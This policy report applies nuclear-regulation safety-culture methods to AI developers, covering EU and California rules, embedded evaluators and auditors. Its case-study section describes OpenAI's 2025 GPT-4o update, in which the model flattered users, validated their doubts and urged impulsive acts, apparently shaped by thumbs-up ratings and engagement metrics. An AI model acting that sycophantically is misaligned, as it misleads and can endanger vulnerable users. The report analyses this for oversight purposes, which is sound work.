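**The EU's risk-culture measure.** The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to METR's guide to frontier AI rules, signatories must assess and manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

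They must also promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives examples. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. It doesn't retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks.

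Much of this resembles the NRC's idea of a safety-conscious work environment. Another of the Code's examples is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The NRC's commissioners ruled out this kind of evidence in 2004. But these are only examples, so a developer can choose other ways to promote a good culture, and it can interpret the results of any survey it runs itself. The Code's provisions for independent evaluators are mainly about testing models.

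Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..."). The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but these duties don't mention safety culture. Signs of a poor culture would probably matter most as supporting evidence that a developer had failed in one of them.

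**Whistleblowers in California.** The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a violation of the law, but not those who warn of a serious danger to the public that breaks no law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, closed part of this gap in January 2026. It allows employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents to warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it.

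Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and inform its officers and directors every quarter. An engineer outside the covered group who notices the same danger must rely on other laws. The Institute for Law and AI says a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect disclosures about a company's failure to respond to such dangers, even if the company had broken no law.

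These rules protect individuals who speak up, which is one part of a safety-conscious work environment. SB 53 has no equivalent of the NRC's chilling effect letter, which addresses a general reluctance among workers to raise concerns. If a developer's anonymous channel receives no reports for a year, the staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report it, and the law doesn't require an outsider to find out which.

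In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared these staff to examiners who work inside banks (Anthropic, October 2026, "An update on independent evaluators"). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

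This kind of access could reveal a lot about culture. METR's staff may be able to see how people talk about risks and what happens when somebody objects to a decision, which is also why NRC assessors watch meetings. But being able to observe a culture is different from having a duty to assess it. The comparison with bank examiners is also weak because METR has less power. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank has to cooperate. METR can publish criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything, and it has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

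OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November (OpenAI, November 2026, "Our first phase of embedded assessments"). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope matters because an assessor brought in to examine a technical safeguard may have no reason to interview the people who decided how much testing it needed.

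Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI companies focused on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and rarely covered safety culture. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so three of OpenAI's four assessors should at least be familiar with the case for assessing safety culture.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, December 2026, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor"). The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

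Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover culture. In a narrow audit of internal controls, auditors might only check that the right people signed off on each decision, while in a broader one they could ask whether those people felt free to refuse.

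The companies will also hire the firms that audit them. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A nuclear licensee in Column 4 hires its own culture assessor too, but the NRC checks the work. The accord's audits would need a similar check before outsiders could trust them as much.

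## Applying the scheme to an AI developer, part by part

This section treats a well-documented failure at an AI developer as an NRC inspector would treat a fault at a reactor. The application is this report's own, and neither the NRC nor OpenAI has proposed it.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

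OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made its model too flattering. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

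The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had thought the update seemed off and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result, but an inspector would want to know who read that channel.

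### Is it a finding, and how serious is it?

An inspector first needs a standard that the company failed to meet. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), a self-imposed standard is enough, provided the company could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, is the obvious candidate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes its instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI knew about the risk and could have delayed the release, so the failure looks foreseeable and preventable.

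Identifying exactly what OpenAI did wrong is harder. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) distinguishes a faulty condition from the performance deficiency that caused it. If a pump fails because of an inadequate maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the procedure, not the pump. In OpenAI's case, the condition is the flattering model, and the deficiency is releasing it without checking it against the Model Spec.

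But OpenAI's launch process didn't require that check. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use. So staff seem to have followed the existing procedure, and OpenAI could argue that the Model Spec describes an aim, not a condition for every release. An inspector could reply, probably more convincingly, that a company with a standard needs some way to tell whether its products meet it. After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, so a repeat would be much easier to write up.

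The next step is to choose a colour, which for many reactor findings depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green covers an increase of up to one in a million, White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red anything higher. Nobody has a comparable number for a chatbot, but the NRC also has a qualitative method, which considers safety margins and how many layers of protection remained.

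By that method, the GPT‑4o update does fairly badly. Every check before launch either missed the problem or failed to stop the release, and only monitoring after launch worked. Many people were also exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. But OpenAI acted within days, and nobody has shown how much harm this version did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but these cases were not all linked to one update.

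White seems about right, though Green is defensible. Two competent inspectors could disagree, and they would have no agreed method for settling it.

### Which label fits?

Under the NRC's rules before 2026, the inspector would choose one of 23 labels. At least three are defensible, each in a different cross-cutting area.

| Label | Area | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bias (H.14) | Human performance | OpenAI launched despite the testers' doubts | The test results and user data were good |
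| Operating Experience (P.5) | PI&R | The risk was well known, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022 | OpenAI was already working on its own tests |
| Free Flow of Information (S.3) | SCWE | The Slack discussion may not have reached the people who made the decision | There is no evidence that anyone held back |

Conservative Bias is the aspect that fits best. Under it, OpenAI should have asked whether it had enough evidence to release the update, but it asked instead whether the testers' doubts were strong enough to justify holding the update back.

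Under the 2026 rules, an inspector no longer has to choose between Conservative Bias and Challenge the Unknown (H.11, stopping when conditions are uncertain), because both count as human performance. But the inspector must still decide whether this was mainly a poor decision, a failure to act on a known problem or a failure of communication. This choice matters because a single SCWE finding can produce a theme, while a human performance theme requires 20 findings.

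The company's incentives may also have been an underlying weakness, and none of the 23 labels covers them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose, which may have influenced the decision. The NRC has an attribute for incentives (X.1), but reserves it for deeper inspections.

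The inspector might write a second finding about the fix. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, itself one of the updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but it would lead an inspector to consider the label Resolution (P.3).

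### What the scheme needs, and whether AI oversight has it

One case can be labelled without much machinery. Counting labels across many cases requires six things, and AI oversight has few of them.

Developers' published safety frameworks are the closest thing to a **binding standard**, and California can fine large developers that break theirs. But these frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks. The checks in OpenAI's framework, for example, deal with severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, so a scheme based on them alone would not have covered the GPT‑4o update.

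Vague standards might also force inspectors at an AI developer to drop most small faults, which the labelling scheme relies on. The NRC lets inspectors drop an issue if it is unclear what the standard requires, the question would take considerable effort to settle, and the fault would be Green at most. This rule is sensible at reactors, where most standards are fairly clear.

**The scheme needs a steady flow of findings.** A typical two-reactor site will still get more than 1,100 hours of routine inspection a year after the 2026 cuts. No AI developer has anything similar. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. If inspectors had examined all five and found two human performance faults in each, they would have had ten findings, half the NRC's threshold for a theme.

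Inspectors would need to look at everyday work as well as launches. They might record a skipped review, a test that staff changed after seeing the result, or a fix that was months late. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI may be well placed to notice these problems, but recording them systematically would be a new job.

**A significance scale.** AI inspectors could rate findings by how many people a fault affected, whether the developer could reverse it, and how many safeguards failed. They would also need to work faster than the NRC, which aims to finish rating potentially serious findings within 255 days. On that timetable, the rating for the April 2025 GPT‑4o update would have arrived in January 2026, after OpenAI had replaced GPT‑4o as the default model in August 2025.

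**A system for recording and fixing problems.** NRC inspectors can read a plant's corrective action records and check whether the fixes worked. The NRC tells them to consider checking more of these fixes if the site has a cross-cutting theme. AI developers presumably track bugs and incidents, but the main legal duties concern serious incidents, which are much rarer than the faults recorded at a reactor.

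OpenAI's account shows what such a system would add. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain known limitations when it announces updates. An outsider can check the last promise by reading the announcements, but checking the other two requires access to internal records.

This is probably the easiest of the six to create. Developers could start keeping such records without agreeing on a significance scale or waiting for a regulator, and the records would be useful even if nobody counted labels.

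**The scheme needs enough comparable sites.** Nuclear Engineering International counts 95 reactors in the Reactor Oversight Process. The 2023 review of the scheme flagged roughly the top tenth of plants, but a tenth of six AI developers is less than one company. The review also had fifteen years of data, or about 1,400 reactor-years. Six developers would need more than 200 years to produce as much.

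A regulator could partly avoid this problem by comparing a company with its own past or comparing teams within it. If one product group had five times as many overruled warnings as the others, the regulator would have reason to ask why. But the group might just release more products or keep better records, and the regulator would have to rule out those explanations first.

**Power to escalate.** Once a reactor moves to a higher column of the Action Matrix, the NRC keeps it there until the extra inspection is satisfactorily complete, even if the original problem is no longer counted. The European Commission's powers over AI providers depend on breaches of specific duties, and a series of small faults can't trigger progressively closer inspection. A developer could therefore accumulate labels for years and receive only letters in response.

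### Objections to using the labels, and possible replies

The NRC's own staff complained that the labels were subjective, and the GPT‑4o case supports that complaint. A new scheme should therefore start with three areas. It could also let inspectors record a second choice, which the NRC's one-label rule doesn't allow. If a company had eight human performance findings and PI&R was the second choice for six of them, a regulator would know to look at both. The counts would be messier but would reflect the evidence better.

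Companies will also contest labels as they approach a threshold. The usual reply, that a high count should lead to a conversation and not a penalty, would help, but probably less than one might expect. Gavrilas saw effort go into labels near the threshold even though a cross-cutting issue carried no penalty. The public letter was apparently enough reason to argue about the label.

A regulator could keep the first conversation private and publish something only after interviews had confirmed a problem. The public would then learn about possible problems later, but that seems acceptable because the count is a weak signal on its own.

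A more serious difficulty is that the NRC rarely learned from technical findings that staff were afraid to speak up. AI inspectors probably wouldn't either, so they would need protected reports and confidential interviews. McKenna describes one plant where inspectors who looked into this found that staff were willing to raise concerns and felt able to stop work, but also found weaknesses in leadership and workplace respect. Counting labels wouldn't have shown the lack of respect, because no routine label covers it.

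Interviews also helped in the OpenAI case. Journalists learned about the Slack channel from employees, and the company's account doesn't mention it. Some of the people they interviewed insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. This suggests that an assessor would need to offer real confidentiality, although being afraid to talk to a newspaper isn't the same as being afraid to raise a concern at work.

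Finally, regulators have few people who understand organisational behaviour. Commissioner Nieh raised this about the NRC, and it would presumably be true of a new AI regulator too. Extra training seems to help. NRC inspectors who had qualified as safety culture assessors told McKenna's team that the training let them recognise developing problems and discuss them with licensees earlier. Most inspectors get only some individual study, an online course, and discussions within other courses.

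An AI regulator could instead have companies hire qualified outside assessors and then check the assessors' work, as the NRC does with assessments licensees commission in Column 4. To discourage leniency, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. These safeguards matter more for judgements of culture than for most technical tests, because outsiders can't easily repeat an interview to see whether the assessor was too generous.

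### Three alternatives

Instead of counting labels, a regulator could assess an AI developer's culture with three other methods that are already in use or under discussion in the nuclear industry.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary staff inventory | How staff see their workplace, and how this changes over time | Problems at companies that don't take part or don't act on the results | Low: mostly staff time and analysis |
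| Industry peer review | Practices that lag behind those of other companies | Weaknesses that the whole industry shares | Moderate: experienced staff from several companies |
| Periodic direct assessment | Incentives, leaders' behaviour, fear of speaking up | Changes between visits | Highest: qualified assessors and confidential interviews |

**A voluntary inventory.** Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) promotes the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory, a tool launched in June 2025. ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* reports that over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites and several suppliers adopted it in the first year. The inventory sets no targets and isn't a regulatory judgement. Each organisation decides what to do about its results, and ONR can use anonymised data to follow the industry as a whole. A government-commissioned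 review has also recommended that boards assess and actively manage safety culture, and named the inventory as one way to do so.

The lack of consequences probably encourages companies to join and staff to answer honestly, but it also lets a company ignore bad results. At OpenAI, such a tool might have shown that expert testers felt their judgement was given little weight compared with usage data, but only if it had included a question about that. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI, because with only six companies taking part, readers might easily guess which one had the worst score.

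**Peer review.** US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates plants using teams that include staff from other operators. It published its principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, in response to Davis-Besse. The industry later added monitoring panels at most sites. On these panels, managers from different departments meet quarterly to look for early signs of trouble. NRC staff reviewed this monitoring in 2018 and judged it effective. Gavrilas suggested relying more on industry assessments if the NRC abolished the labels.

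Peer review might have worked well in the GPT‑4o case. A reviewer from Anthropic, which had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, would probably have noticed that OpenAI's launch process had no such test. But OpenAI would have had good reason to keep that reviewer out. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, and a visitor could learn a lot about an unreleased model. Nuclear operators have fewer secrets of this kind, and an accident at one plant hurts every operator. AI developers might manage a narrower version, with reviews by retired staff or a neutral body.

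**Direct assessment.** An assessment like the NRC's in Column 4 is the most likely of the three to reveal why OpenAI gave more weight to user data than to its testers. An assessor could interview the testers and the staff who relied on the user data, read the launch decision, and ask what would have delayed the update. The assessment would work best before a failure, when people have less reason to defend what they did.

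The two-year interval also suits AI developers in that Brundage and colleagues count safety culture among the slower-moving parts of a company, which auditors can examine periodically while monitoring models more often. But an assessment every two years could miss a sudden change, such as a new chief executive or a rush to match a competitor, so a regulator should be able to order an extra one.

The inspection workload is manageable because there are so few developers. McKenna estimates that a routine plant assessment takes 60 to 80 inspection hours, with four or five people on site for a week. That looks low, since five people working a full week would put in about 200 hours, although some of them might be trainees. Even at 200 hours each, assessing six developers would take 1,200 hours, about as many as the NRC plans for a year of routine inspection at one two-reactor site. A large AI developer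 might well need several times the 200 hours, because its staff work on many products and the assessors would still be learning the industry.
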